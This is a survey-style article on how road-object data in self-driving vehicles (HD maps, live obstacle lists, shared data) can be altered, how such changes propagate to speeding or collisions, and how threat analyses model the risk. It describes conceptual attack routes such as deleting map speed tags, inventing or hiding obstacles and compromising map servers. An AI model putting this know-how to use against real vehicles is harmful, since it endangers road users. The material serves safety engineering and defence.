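# Unauthorised changes to road-object data in self-driving vehicles: vulnerabilities, attack models and safety consequences

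## What road-object data a self-driving vehicle keeps and who can change it

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. The software relies on road-object data, which are its stored and live records of the road. The stored records include lanes, signs and speed limits. The main live record is the list of nearby obstacles, which the software rebuilds several times a second. An unauthorised change to these data matters more than most database errors because the vehicle acts on them physically. It can drive at the wrong speed if a recorded speed limit is wrong, or hit an obstacle that is missing from the list.

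Much of the research on unauthorised changes to road-object data uses two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, whose code anyone can inspect and run in a simulator. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla keep most of their software private, so researchers learn how it works mainly from what the companies publish.

### One sign and one parked car

A self-driving vehicle on a city street may pass a 50 km/h sign at the kerb and, a little further on, a parked car. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, describes driving software as a pipeline from perception through planning to control. *WIP* (Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), a work-in-progress paper on altered maps, treats sensing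 and localisation as separate functions. The vehicle processes both the sign and the car through all five functions, but it keeps quite different records of them.

First, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) pick up both objects, and small programs called sensor drivers turn the raw signals into images and clouds of points. This data does not yet include labels identifying the sign or the car.

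Localisation means working out where the vehicle itself is. *High-Definition Maps*, a survey by Elghazaly, Frank and colleagues (2023), puts the necessary accuracy at 10 centimetres. To reach it, the software compares sensor readings with the high-definition (HD) map, a stored, detailed record of lanes, signs, signals and traffic rules. The sign can serve as a landmark whatever number it shows, because its position is on the map. The parked car doesn't help with localisation because the map has no entry for it.

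Perception software finds and labels objects. A detection model identifies a car in the camera image and the point cloud, and a tracker follows it from one reading to the next. The result goes into the live object list, a constantly updated record of the positions, sizes and speeds of obstacles. Perception software may also read a speed-limit sign from the camera image, in which case the vehicle holds two values for the limit, a current one from the camera and a stored one from the map. The danger of a false map entry depends largely on how the software is designed to respond when the two values disagree.

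The planner, the software that sets the vehicle's path and speed, uses both objects. Sato and colleagues divide its work into mission planning, which picks a route through the map's network of lanes; behaviour planning, which applies rules such as the speed limit; and motion planning, which shapes the exact path past the parked car. In Apollo, a prediction program between perception and planning estimates whether the car will stay parked or pull out. Control then converts the planned trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Elghazaly and colleagues note that control does not use the map explicitly. A false speed limit therefore reaches control only as a slightly faster trajectory.

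The two records also differ in how long they last. A false entry for the sign stays in the map until someone corrects it, but a single false message about the parked car would be out of date almost at once, so an intruder would probably have to keep sending it. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives example intervals for Apollo, in which localisation logs a message every 0.1 seconds and prediction every 0.15 seconds.

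### The map, the live list and data from outside

A self-driving vehicle keeps three sets of road-object data: the HD map, the live object list, and data received from other vehicles, roadside equipment and online services.

The HD map has the most elaborate structure. Elghazaly and colleagues found no single standard for its contents and proposed a general model with six layers. Sato and colleagues added a typical update interval for each layer.

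| Layer | What it holds | The sign and the car | Update interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 3D point cloud or images of the surroundings | The signpost, as unlabelled points | Weeks to months |
| Geometric | Points, lines and polygons for lanes, kerbs and signs | The sign's exact position | Days to weeks |
| Semantic | Meaning: sign types, speed limits, lane directions | "Speed limit, 50 km/h" | Days to weeks |
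| Road connectivity | Which lanes join which | Neither | Days to weeks |
| Priors | Patterns from past trips, such as traffic flow and parking | How likely a car is to be parked there | Every few hours |
| Real-time | Traffic, closures, positions and speeds of other vehicles | The car, if another vehicle reports it | Continuous |

The sign thus has several entries, and changing each one would have a different effect. In the classification by Sato and colleagues, changing the sign's position misleads localisation, while changing the speed limit misleads the behaviour planner. An intruder who wanted the vehicle to speed could change just the speed limit in the semantic layer, without altering the geometry.

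The intervals are rough. Sato and colleagues take them from *Operational Behavior of a High Definition Map Application* (2020), a white paper by the Automotive Edge Computing Consortium, an industry association. Its main scheme has four layers, sorted by how fast their contents change: a day or longer for lanes and signals, hours for road works, minutes for fallen objects and illegally parked vehicles, and seconds for moving traffic. Other schemes use different numbers of layers. BMW used two in its experiments, the map suppliers HERE and TomTom use three, and *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes a seven-layer Chinese standard from Tsinghua.

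Companies and governments also disagree about what an HD map includes. AECC reports that HERE, Volvo and a Toyota research unit limited it to the slow-changing layers, while TomTom, Waymo and the Japanese and European governments expected it to include moving objects as well. For security, how the data reach the vehicle matters more than whether they are called part of the map, and real-time data come from outside the vehicle over a network.

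According to Dede and colleagues, vehicles can send each other their location, direction, speed, braking status and steering wheel position. An internet connection adds information about traffic, routes and road conditions. In cooperative perception, vehicles or roadside units share the objects they detect so that each has a fuller picture than its own sensors provide. For example, a van further up the street could report the parked car before the vehicle's own sensors detect it.

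### How modules pass the data along

Driving software consists of modules, which are separate programs such as a sensor driver, the perception program or the planner. They exchange data mostly through publish-subscribe messaging. One module publishes data on a named topic, and every module that subscribes to the topic receives it. According to Deng and colleagues, most multi-module driving systems work this way. In Apollo, camera images and point clouds have separate topics. The obstacle detector subscribes to both and publishes its results, and the prediction module subscribes to those results. Later modules pass data on in the same way, ending with control.

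Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Report*, modelled Apollo 7.0 by reading the relevant parts of its more than 500,000 lines of code. Their model has 61 components and 341 ports. The planner subscribes, through its configuration file, to predicted obstacles, the vehicle's position and the state of the chassis, so a parked car reaches the planner as a message on the prediction topic.

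Apollo's messaging software, Cyber RT, is vulnerable because it lets several components publish on the same topic. Dantas and colleagues point out that, without added countermeasures, any component can publish any data, including data that safety-critical functions use. A compromised module with no role in perception could in principle publish data about an obstacle that does not exist. Researchers have also documented modules with more permission to publish than they need.

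### Who may write to each store

Many parties have good reason to change an HD map. Waymo (2020) described how it made its maps at the time. Staff drove sensor-equipped cars down every street, lidar built a 3D picture, and processing turned this into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signal positions, which the company tested before sending it to the fleet. After that, any car that detected a change in the road uploaded the data automatically, and the other cars received the change, "in some cases" after a further check by the mapping team. Presumably no person checked the other changes. More recently, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists HD maps among the outputs of Waymo's large AI model.

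Carmakers can also buy map data. In April 2026, HERE Technologies and Baidu Maps announced plans for a joint product for carmakers that would include lane-level navigation and map data for speed assistance. When several organisations share one map system, someone has to control who can access it. AECC's *Enabling Trusted HD Mapping Data Updates in a Multi-organizational Distributed Edge* (2023), a trial by Toyota and Intel, addresses this problem.

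Legitimate changes are frequent. AECC's 2020 paper estimates that a car driven 1,000 kilometres a month meets road works 2.3 times a day, based on a figure of 25 road works per kilometre per year, and each encounter is an occasion to update the map. In one of the paper's two basic arrangements, a change enters the map only after dozens of vehicles confirm it. This would stop an intruder who sends a false report from one car, but not one who controls the server that counts the confirmations.

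Sato and colleagues describe three routes to a false map, none of which requires access to the vehicle's internal computers or wiring:

- An intruder could compromise an organisation in the supply chain, such as a third-party mapping service or the operator of the server that distributes the map.
- An intruder could corrupt the update process, either with false reports or with a fake sign or fake lane markings that mapping vehicles then record.
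- Where a map draws on OpenStreetMap, which anyone can edit, an intruder could edit it.

Attacks through OpenStreetMap seem to be more a future possibility than a present danger. Sato and colleagues' commercial example is Uber, which edited OpenStreetMap to improve routing in poorly mapped areas, a very different use from lane-level driving. The supply chain is more worrying, because one altered copy on a server reaches every vehicle that downloads it. An intruder could also attack the vehicle's program for requesting pieces of the map from the server, or the copy that the vehicle keeps, but this would normally affect only one vehicle.

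Far fewer parties have a legitimate reason to write to the live object list. Sensor drivers supply the raw data, perception writes the entries, and prediction adds expected movements. All of these run inside the vehicle, so an attacker needs either access to its software or a way to deceive its sensors.

By contrast, the store for outside data is meant to accept reports from strangers. Any passing car, roadside unit or traffic service may contribute, and the vehicle's maker controls few of them. The receiving software can check a sender's credentials and whether the report is plausible, but a sender with valid credentials can still send a false position for the parked car.

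### Data tampering and sensor spoofing

Data tampering and sensor spoofing can each add a nonexistent parked car to a vehicle's road-object data. Data tampering means changing a record or message without permission, after gaining access to the system that stores, processes or sends it. Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor false signals from outside, such as laser pulses that imitate reflections from a car, so that the vehicle creates the false record itself.

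Dantas and colleagues distinguish similarly between insiders, who exploit the messaging between modules, and outsiders, who attack through sensors and other public interfaces. In their example, an outsider broadcasts false satellite signals, and the localisation module, though working as designed, publishes the wrong vehicle position. An insider instead intercepts the correct position on its way to the perception module and changes it.

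Which defences can work depends largely on where the false data enters. A digital signature can reveal that someone altered a message in transit, but it is useless against a spoofed sensor, because the genuine perception module would sign the false entry. Comparing camera and lidar data may expose a spoofed lidar, but it will not catch an entry that an intruder adds afterwards.

Some attacks both deceive sensors and change stored data. For example, fake lane markings on the road deceive a mapping vehicle's sensors and end up as a false entry in the map, which Sato and colleagues class as map tampering. Dantas and colleagues use the term differently. They follow STRIDE, a common checklist of threat types, and class a forged message as spoofing, reserving "tampering" for attacks on software functions and hardware.

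### Automation levels and reliance on the map

How much harm false data can do depends partly on whether a person is supervising the vehicle. The engineering society SAE defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, with no need for a driver). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver constantly supervises and responds to whatever the system misses. At Level 4 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on certain types of road, without needing a human driver to step in. The levels describe who is responsible for driving, not how capable the technology is, a point Tesla emphasises in *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval. If the stored speed limit is wrong, a Level 2 driver can notice and brake, but a Level 4 vehicle has to detect the error from its other data.

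Waymo operates at Level 4 and still uses HD maps. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company calls the map a "prior", meaning existing knowledge that the software weighs alongside sensor data. The software relies on live sensing for detours and temporary stop signs. Waymo finds the map most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Sato and colleagues expect a false map to do the most harm in similar conditions, because snow or faded lane markings leave the sensors with less information to contradict it.

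Waymo also runs a separate onboard check of every planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This check could stop a car from driving at 80 in a 50 zone, but not if it takes the speed limit from the same altered map.

Tesla relies much less on stored maps, but it still uses them. Its driver-assistance product is a Level 2 system that works mainly from cameras, but Tesla tells drivers on the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* to download the latest maps because they improve accuracy. The car sets its speed using the driver's chosen profile, navigation data, past data from other Teslas, the speed of surrounding traffic and posted limits. Tesla has also asked European regulators to let the system exceed the detected limit in certain cases to match the traffic. A false speed limit would therefore be only one of several inputs, although navigation data and fleet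 history also come from outside the car. Besides its Level 2 system, Tesla runs a small robotaxi service, for which it had confirmed 380,000 unsupervised miles, as Electrek reported in August 2026.

The best technical evidence on Baidu is older. Elghazaly and colleagues describe Apollo as using two stored maps, a point cloud for localisation and a separate map of lanes and rules, so the open-source version depends heavily on maps. Baidu reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides for its Apollo Go service in the last quarter of 2025. The open-source code does not show how far those robotaxis depend on stored maps today, and a weakness found in the code may not exist in the robotaxis.

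The industry is moving away from pipelines of separate modules. *Maps for Autonomous Driving* (2025) traces a progression from HD maps to lighter maps and then to implicit maps that a model holds in learned form. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Waymo's own shift from many specialised models to a few large ones, and names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as going further. Waymo's large model still produces explicit objects and road elements, partly so that other software can check them, and an intruder could in theory alter these. A system that goes straight from camera images to steering may have no separate entry for the parked car, so an intruder would have to attack the images or the model instead.

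## How a false entry leads to speeding or a collision

In a vehicle with separate modules, a false record becomes dangerous once the planner acts on it. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on how soon the vehicle uses other data to correct the record, and on its stopping distance.

### Stopping distance

A vehicle that brakes to a halt covers the distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers during the delay. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

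With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 23 metres to stop, 6.9 metres during the delay and 16.1 metres while braking. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) it needs about 52 metres, 11.1 metres during the delay and 41.2 metres while braking.

Suppose the vehicle first detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead. At 50 km/h it stops in time. At 80 km/h it has only 18.9 metres left when the brakes take effect, so it hits the obstacle at √(22.2² − 2 × 6 × 18.9) = 16.3 m/s, or about 59 km/h.

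| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Outcome if the obstacle is first seen at 30 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | Stops 7 m short |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | Hits it at 15 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | Hits it at 42 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | Hits it at 59 km/h |

The vehicle could stop in time from any speed up to about 58 km/h. If it had detected the obstacle at 60 metres, it could have stopped in time from all four speeds. A raised speed limit is therefore most dangerous where the sensors have a short view of the road ahead, such as on a bend or beside a row of parked vans.

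### A raised speed limit

In Autoware, map-makers tag each stretch of lane with a speed limit. If a stretch of urban road has no tag, the software uses a default of 50 km/h, according to the *Lane* page of Autoware's mapping guide. Deleting the tag from a 30 km/h street would raise the limit to 50 km/h without any false number in the map, and the stopping distance would grow from 10 metres to 23.

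The planner treats the limit as a maximum, so the vehicle won't always reach it. Slower traffic may hold it back, and Autoware has settings separate from the map that cap the vehicle's speed and slow it in curves. On a clear, straight road, the vehicle would probably speed up to the false limit. It could then have too little room to stop, even if its list of obstacles were entirely correct.

The planner could correct the false speed limit if it received the limit that the camera reads from a roadside sign. Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner* describes the program that adjusts speed to traffic rules. The program's inputs include the map, predicted obstacles, lidar points and traffic-light states, but no speed limits read from signs. Unless a developer adds a check against roadside signs elsewhere, the false limit remains uncorrected.

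### A deleted or changed sign

Changing the number on a stored speed-limit sign has the effect just described. Deleting a stored stop sign works differently, because it removes the entry that would make the planner stop the car.

Autoware's *Stop Line* describes how the planner takes the position of the stop line from the map, adds a stopping point just before it, and sets the planned speed beyond that point to zero. The planner lifts this restriction once the vehicle has stood still for the required time. If the map has no stop line in the vehicle's lane, the planner skips these steps and the vehicle enters the junction at whatever speed the other rules allow. The vehicle can still brake for a crossing car on the live object list, but only if it detects the car early enough.

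A self-driving vehicle gets a traffic light's position from its stored map and its colour from live perception. If the colour is missing, Autoware by default stops a real vehicle but lets a simulated one go. A simulated attack that blocks the colour messages could therefore look more dangerous than it would be on the road.

The map can also protect a vehicle when someone tampers with the physical sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied driving software that had to find stop signs by camera. They printed signs with patterns that earlier attacks had designed to make detection software miss the sign, and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They fed the measured detection rates into a simulator that ran an object tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller.

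The most effective pattern hid the sign from the detector 71% of the time, yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line illegally at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). The detector always found the sign often enough for the tracker to register it while the car could still brake in time. At 30 mph, the last point for braking was about 15 metres away, which matches a deceleration of 6 m/s² with no delay. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the rest of the driving software, the violation rate rose by around 70%. An intruder inside the software might not need such a careful design, because he could delete every detection of the sign.

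### A missing or displaced obstacle

If an obstacle is missing from the live object list, the planner does not slow the car down for it. Suppose a car approaches a stationary van at 50 km/h and the van enters the list only when it is 15 metres away. With the same delay and braking as before, the car hits the van at 35 km/h, even though it kept to the speed limit.

A deletion can also make a stopped vehicle start moving. Autoware stops for pedestrians on a crossing and moves off once they have cleared it, according to Autoware's *Crosswalk*. If someone deleted a pedestrian from the list, the vehicle could start too early.

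An obstacle recorded in the wrong place can be nearly as dangerous as a missing one. If the list places the van 10 metres too far away, and the planner brakes at 6 m/s² to stop at the recorded position, the car is still travelling at 39 km/h when it reaches the real van. A sideways error could place the van outside the lane, so the planner does not brake.

Later sensor readings, or data that reach the planner by another route, may correct the list. Autoware's planner receives lidar points as well as the object list. According to Autoware's *Detection area element*, the map can mark an area where the vehicle must stop if either the points or the list show an obstacle. To hide a van there, an intruder would have to alter both inputs or remove the area from the map.

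### An invented obstacle

Stopping when either source shows an obstacle protects against deletions, but it also lets a false obstacle in one source stop the vehicle. If the vehicle stopped only when both sources agreed, deleting an obstacle from one source would be enough to hide it.

The planner may respond to an invented obstacle by braking hard, which endangers the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are driving at 50 km/h, 14 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that doesn't exist. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a little over 30 km/h. A gap of about 21 metres would have prevented the collision.

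An invented parked car could send the vehicle across the centre line, because Autoware's default settings allow its static obstacle avoidance to use the opposite lane to pass a parked vehicle. The planner would still take account of oncoming traffic on its list, so a head-on collision would probably require a second error, such as an oncoming car missing from the list. An invented obstacle that remains on the list could also strand the vehicle in a junction.

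### Whether sensors correct obstacles sooner than speed limits

Sensors seem likely to correct a false obstacle record sooner than a false speed limit, because cameras and lidar measure a parked car many times a second, while a vehicle passes a speed-limit sign only occasionally. This argument is convincing for a planner that takes its limit only from the map. It is less certain for the many production cars that also read signs with a camera, because their rules for combining the map and camera limits differ.

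Some rules rank signs read by the camera above map data. Polestar's *Limitations for automatic speed limiter* gives the highest priority to physical signs that the car passes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958*, which sets requirements for speed-assistance systems in new vehicles, states that numerical signs should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. In good conditions the system must identify the new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, in which time a car at 80 km/h travels 44 metres. In a road test it must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. Under these rules a false map limit should last only until the next legible sign. But the regulation covers driver assistance, and it lets carmakers switch the system off while an automated system controls the speed.

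Other rules go back to the map when there is no recent sign. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes an early prototype that adopts the map's limit once the last camera reading is too old, unless a nearby road with a different limit makes the map ambiguous. With such a rule, a false map limit could return on a long road with few signs. An older edition of Tesla's *Speed Assist* manual page describes a system that compares signs with GPS data and uses GPS data alone where there are no signs. Tesla's *Speed Assist* page for the Model Y lists an incorrect or outdated map database among the causes of wrong limits.

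A camera can also miss signs. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 speed-limit signs in road works. The system never misread a number, but it recognised only 54% of the signs, largely because of fog and night-time rain. In nine of the ten recordings, it recognised the first or second sign. The camera would probably have corrected a false map limit, though sometimes only at the second sign.

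The map and camera can also agree on the wrong speed limit. Bargeton and colleagues found that both sources gave 80 km/h on a motorway exit where the correct limit was 50. The map system had apparently matched the car to the wrong road, and the camera had read a sign for the main carriageway. The team's prototype kept the correct limit because it ignored any increase while the car was still in the exit lane.

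The argument about obstacles also has a weakness, because new sensor readings help little if the intruder alters every message between perception and the planner. An obstacle attack also needs only a few seconds. If a van would normally come into view at 60 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h has 2.7 seconds before it can no longer stop in time. Hiding the van for that long is enough to cause a collision, whereas a false speed limit might last for kilometres before the vehicle meets an obstacle it can't avoid. Sensors usually have more opportunities to correct an obstacle record than a speed limit, but much less time to do so.

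### From attack to crash

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph that traces the error from the sensor to its physical result and gives the conditions under which the error spreads from one module to the next. In several of these graphs, the error produces the false records described above.

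| False record | Example of an attack | Conditions for the chain to continue | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented obstacle | Laser pulses that imitate reflections | Lidar outweighs the other sensors; the obstacle appears close | Braking |
| Missing obstacle | A printed pattern that hides an object from the camera | No other sensor contributes; the error persists; the object is close | Collision |
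| Displaced obstacle | A printed pattern that misleads the tracker | No other sensor contributes; the attacker controls the error precisely | Braking or collision |
| Missed sign | A printed pattern on the sign | No map data; a suitable traffic situation | Traffic violation |

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can stop an attack at an early stage, before it leads to speeding or a collision. If an attacker hides a car from the lidar, the camera may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against sensor fusion, so the success rates of the other 55 may not predict how well those attacks work on real vehicles.

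An error that lasts for one sensor reading usually has little effect, because trackers tolerate brief gaps. But tracking can make an error worse. In a trial on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The self-driving vehicle therefore lost its forecast of the car's movement, even though its sensors had detected the car throughout.

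A fake obstacle has to seem close to cause hard braking, but lidar spoofing is difficult at close range, especially within 5 metres. An attacker might instead fake a moving car further away, if the prediction software forecasts that the car will cross the vehicle's path. Other errors cause a collision only in particular traffic situations, such as when the vehicle misses a stop sign and another road user is in the way.

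The graphs show possible routes to a crash but not how likely each one is. They also cover only sensor attacks, not network attacks. An intruder who can rewrite the object list could easily make an obstacle close, precise and persistent, so several of the conditions that stop sensor attacks would probably not stop this one. The intruder would still need a suitable traffic situation and a planner with no other data contradicting the false record.

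*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers intruders of this kind. It reviews 21 studies, selected from 9,748 search results and further papers found through citations, in which an attack on a machine-learning model made the whole vehicle fail, for example by crashing, leaving its path, changing speed or ignoring a sign. In one study, malware altered the results of detection, tracking and sensor fusion so that a car ahead seemed to disappear or a pedestrian seemed to enter the road, which led to unwanted acceleration or emergency braking.

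The taxonomy distinguishes targeted attacks, which are meant to cause a particular failure, from untargeted ones, in which the attacker causes an arbitrary error and observes what the vehicle does. Deleting the van just before the last chance to brake would be a targeted attack. Targeted attacks are more effective but require more knowledge of the driving software.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found roughly as many successful attacks on vehicles with sensor fusion as on vehicles without it, and concluded that fusion remains vulnerable. The count doesn't show that fusion is useless, since they included only studies that reported a failure of the whole vehicle. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, note that the few studies that demonstrate dangerous driving rarely establish the range of situations in which it would occur.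 There is even less evidence for stored records, because none of the 21 studies in the taxonomy attacked a localisation or mapping module.

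## Threat analyses and models of how an attack spreads

Before a vehicle is built, engineers can analyse its design for ways to falsify road-object data. They list what an intruder might change, trace the steps needed to change it, and estimate how difficult and how harmful each attack would be. Such an analysis gives weaker evidence than a test because nobody attacks a real system. But it covers stored maps as well as live obstacle lists, and it can compare attacks that start in different places, such as a map server and a car's Bluetooth connection.

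### Risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434

The main international standard for analysing threats to vehicles is ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which engineers usually call ISO/SAE 21434. It applies to the electronic systems of production vehicles, from design to decommissioning, and leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. UN vehicle regulations require carmakers to assess cybersecurity risks, and the standard provides a method for doing so, called threat analysis and risk assessment.

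The method uses seven linked terms. Here they are applied to the 50 km/h limit in a car's stored map, with illustrative ratings.

| Term | Meaning | The stored speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | An object that has value and properties worth protecting | The map entry "50 km/h", whose integrity matters |
| Damage scenario | A harmful consequence for a road user | The car drives at 80 km/h and hits an obstacle first seen at 30 metres |
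| Threat scenario | A potential cause of that damage | Someone changes the entry to 80 |
| Attack path | The deliberate actions that carry out the threat | Break into the map server, change the entry, wait for the car to download it |
| Attack feasibility | How easy those actions are | Low |
| Impact | The estimated size of the harm | Severe |
| Risk | Feasibility and impact combined | High enough to need a response |

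Analysts rate an attack's impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), each rating must be negligible, moderate, major or severe, and the safety rating must follow ISO 26262, the standard for accidental failures. A false speed limit would rate as negligible for privacy but severe for safety, because a collision at 59 km/h can kill a pedestrian.

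Rating an attack's feasibility takes more judgement. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) describes three accepted ways to do it. The most detailed is based on how long the attack takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, and how easily and for how long the attacker can get at the target. For example, breaking into a map server takes expertise but can be done from anywhere, while changing the copy in one car through its diagnostic socket might take less skill but requires getting inside the car. When several paths lead to the same damage, the rating is that of the easiest path.

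The carmaker can then reduce the risk by checking the map's speed limit against roadside signs, avoid it by not using speed limits from the map, share it with another company, or accept it.

Under the ISO/SAE standard, engineers may consider systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, but these systems are out of scope. A carmaker could therefore follow the standard closely without examining the server, where a single change would reach every car. The highest impact rating is "severe", so one crash and fifty crashes can receive the same rating.

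Another difficulty is deciding whether the driver's influence belongs in the feasibility score or the impact score. Benyahya and colleagues include the automation level in the feasibility score, because a driver or remote operator can step in. In their example, an attack on satellite positioning could rise from medium feasibility at Level 4 to high at Level 5. An earlier method, TARA+, instead includes the driver's ability to control the car in the impact score. This seems more suitable for a false speed limit, because an attentive driver makes a crash less likely but does not make the map server harder to break into.

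Krzeszewski (2025) reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that a working group was developing a second edition of the standard in December 2025. A companion draft, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), covers assurance levels and targets for attack feasibility.

### Altered maps and obstacles in STRIDE studies

A risk assessment can rate only the threats that analysts have identified, and many analysts find them with the STRIDE checklist, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system and checks each part for the six types. For a map download, an intruder might impersonate the server, change a speed limit in transit, or block the download so that the car keeps an outdated map. Abuabed, Alsadeh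 and Taweel combined STRIDE with attack trees and a five-by-five risk matrix in a method that follows ISO/SAE 21434.

Software can apply the checklist automatically, but it produces long lists of threats. Benyahya and colleagues used a Microsoft tool to analyse the main driving computer of a planned Level 4 vehicle for passengers and goods, and it generated 550 threats. They removed duplicates and threats that existing protections could adequately handle, then grouped the rest into 40 scenarios. The tool's automotive template did not fully cover autonomous driving, so it could have missed threats specific to maps or obstacle lists.

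Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, list 42 threats. They give each one a DREAD score, which averages marks for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Several entries concern road-object data:

| Threat | Data at risk | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed messages on the vehicle's internal network | Live records, including obstacles | 3.0 |
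| Fake obstacles in fog | Live object list | 2.6 |
| Fake vehicle-to-vehicle message | Shared obstacle data | 3.2 |
| Compromised roadside unit | Shared road data | 3.6 |
| Attack on synchronisation between cloud and vehicle | Possibly stored data, including maps | 3.4 |

None of the 42 names the stored map. The synchronisation attack comes closest, since a car may receive its map that way.

The scores are a poor guide to which attack matters most. Message tampering and false satellite positioning both get 4 for damage, but false positioning has a higher overall score, 3.8, mainly because it gets 4 for affected users and message tampering gets 1. That difference doesn't matter to a passenger in the one affected car. The table also contains arithmetic errors, such as giving 2.6 for a memory attack on the vehicle's modem when the marks average 3.2.

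Dantas and colleagues started from accidents instead of a general checklist. In their model of Apollo, they identified 4 hazards, such as a wrong distance between the vehicle and other objects, and 21 situations that could cause them. They used these to decide which modules and topics needed protection, then described the threats using STRIDE. Under this approach, a stored record needs protection if a false value in it could cause one of the accidents.

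They then wrote rules for how far an intruder could get. Under these rules, outsiders can reach any component that receives data from a public interface such as Bluetooth, and insiders can attack any topic that no cryptography protects. In less than two seconds, a program applied the rules to the whole model and found 246 attack paths, 152 for outsiders and 94 for insiders.

Some attack paths end at the records that the planner uses. Dantas and colleagues list 24 paths from the lidar to the obstacle topic, 18 from the front left camera and 6 from the front radar. The counts are a poor guide to how likely an attack is, because a sensor with many connections produces many paths even if every one is hard to use. An insider could also alter the map on its way to the planner, a path the team had not found in earlier research.

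### Attack trees and attack graphs

Analysts break an attack into steps to judge how hard it would be. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways to reach it underneath. If the goal is to give the planner a false speed limit of 80 km/h, one branch might be "change the map on the server" and another "change the copy in the car". Either would be enough, so an OR joins them. Changing the copy in the car might require both access to the car's storage and a stolen key to sign the altered map, so an AND joins those. Each combination of steps that achieves the goal is an attack path.

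Benyahya and colleagues drew an attack tree for false satellite positioning with six paths, only one of which needed an AND node, where the attacker must complete several steps rather than any one of them. They chose trees because people find them easier to read. But a tree describes one goal at a time, so a step that is used in several attacks has to appear in several places.

An attack graph avoids this repetition. In *Towards a Formalisation of Expert's Knowledge for an Automatic Construction* (Klaudel and Rataj, 2021), each point of the graph is an attacker's position or a state of the whole system, and each arrow is a single attack step. The car's communication unit appears once, with arrows towards the map, the brakes and the door locks. A program can then search the graph for a route to any of them.

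Attack graphs grow very fast, so many methods simplify them by assuming that an attacker never loses access already gained. This lets a program analyse networks with more than 50,000 connections. The assumption is doubtful for a vehicle, because an intruder who crashes a network switch, or sets off an alarm that disconnects the car, may cut off their own route to the planner.

Researchers have also added time, cost and probability to attack trees. *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022) surveys methods that turn these trees into automata, abstract machines that move between a fixed set of states. A program can then calculate an attack's cost or its probability of success within a time limit. Some of these methods use attack-fault trees, which combine deliberate attacks with accidental failures. They would suit an attack on the stored speed limit well, because the worst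 outcome may need both an altered map and a camera that misses the roadside sign in fog.

### The SCORE model

SCORE is a method for building an attack graph from a vehicle's design and finding the easiest attack in it. *An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment* (Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues, 2024) extended it to cover monitoring and applied it to a Level 2 vehicle. Engineers supply diagrams of the hardware, the software and the connections between them, and security experts supply difficulty ratings, which have no unit.

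SCORE represents every software component as an automaton with four states:

| State | Meaning | Example for a program that delivers the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | The attacker has not compromised it | It delivers the correct limit |
| Not available | The attacker has disabled it and cannot use it either | It delivers no map |
| Bad data | It passes on corrupted data but runs no attack code | It delivers a limit of 80 |
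| Malware | It runs the attacker's code | It can falsify any entry and attack other programs |

The bad-data state is especially relevant to road-object data because a false speed limit can travel from the server to the planner as ordinary map data, through programs that all work as designed. Klaudel and Rataj point out that this can take the attacker much less effort than taking over every program along the way.

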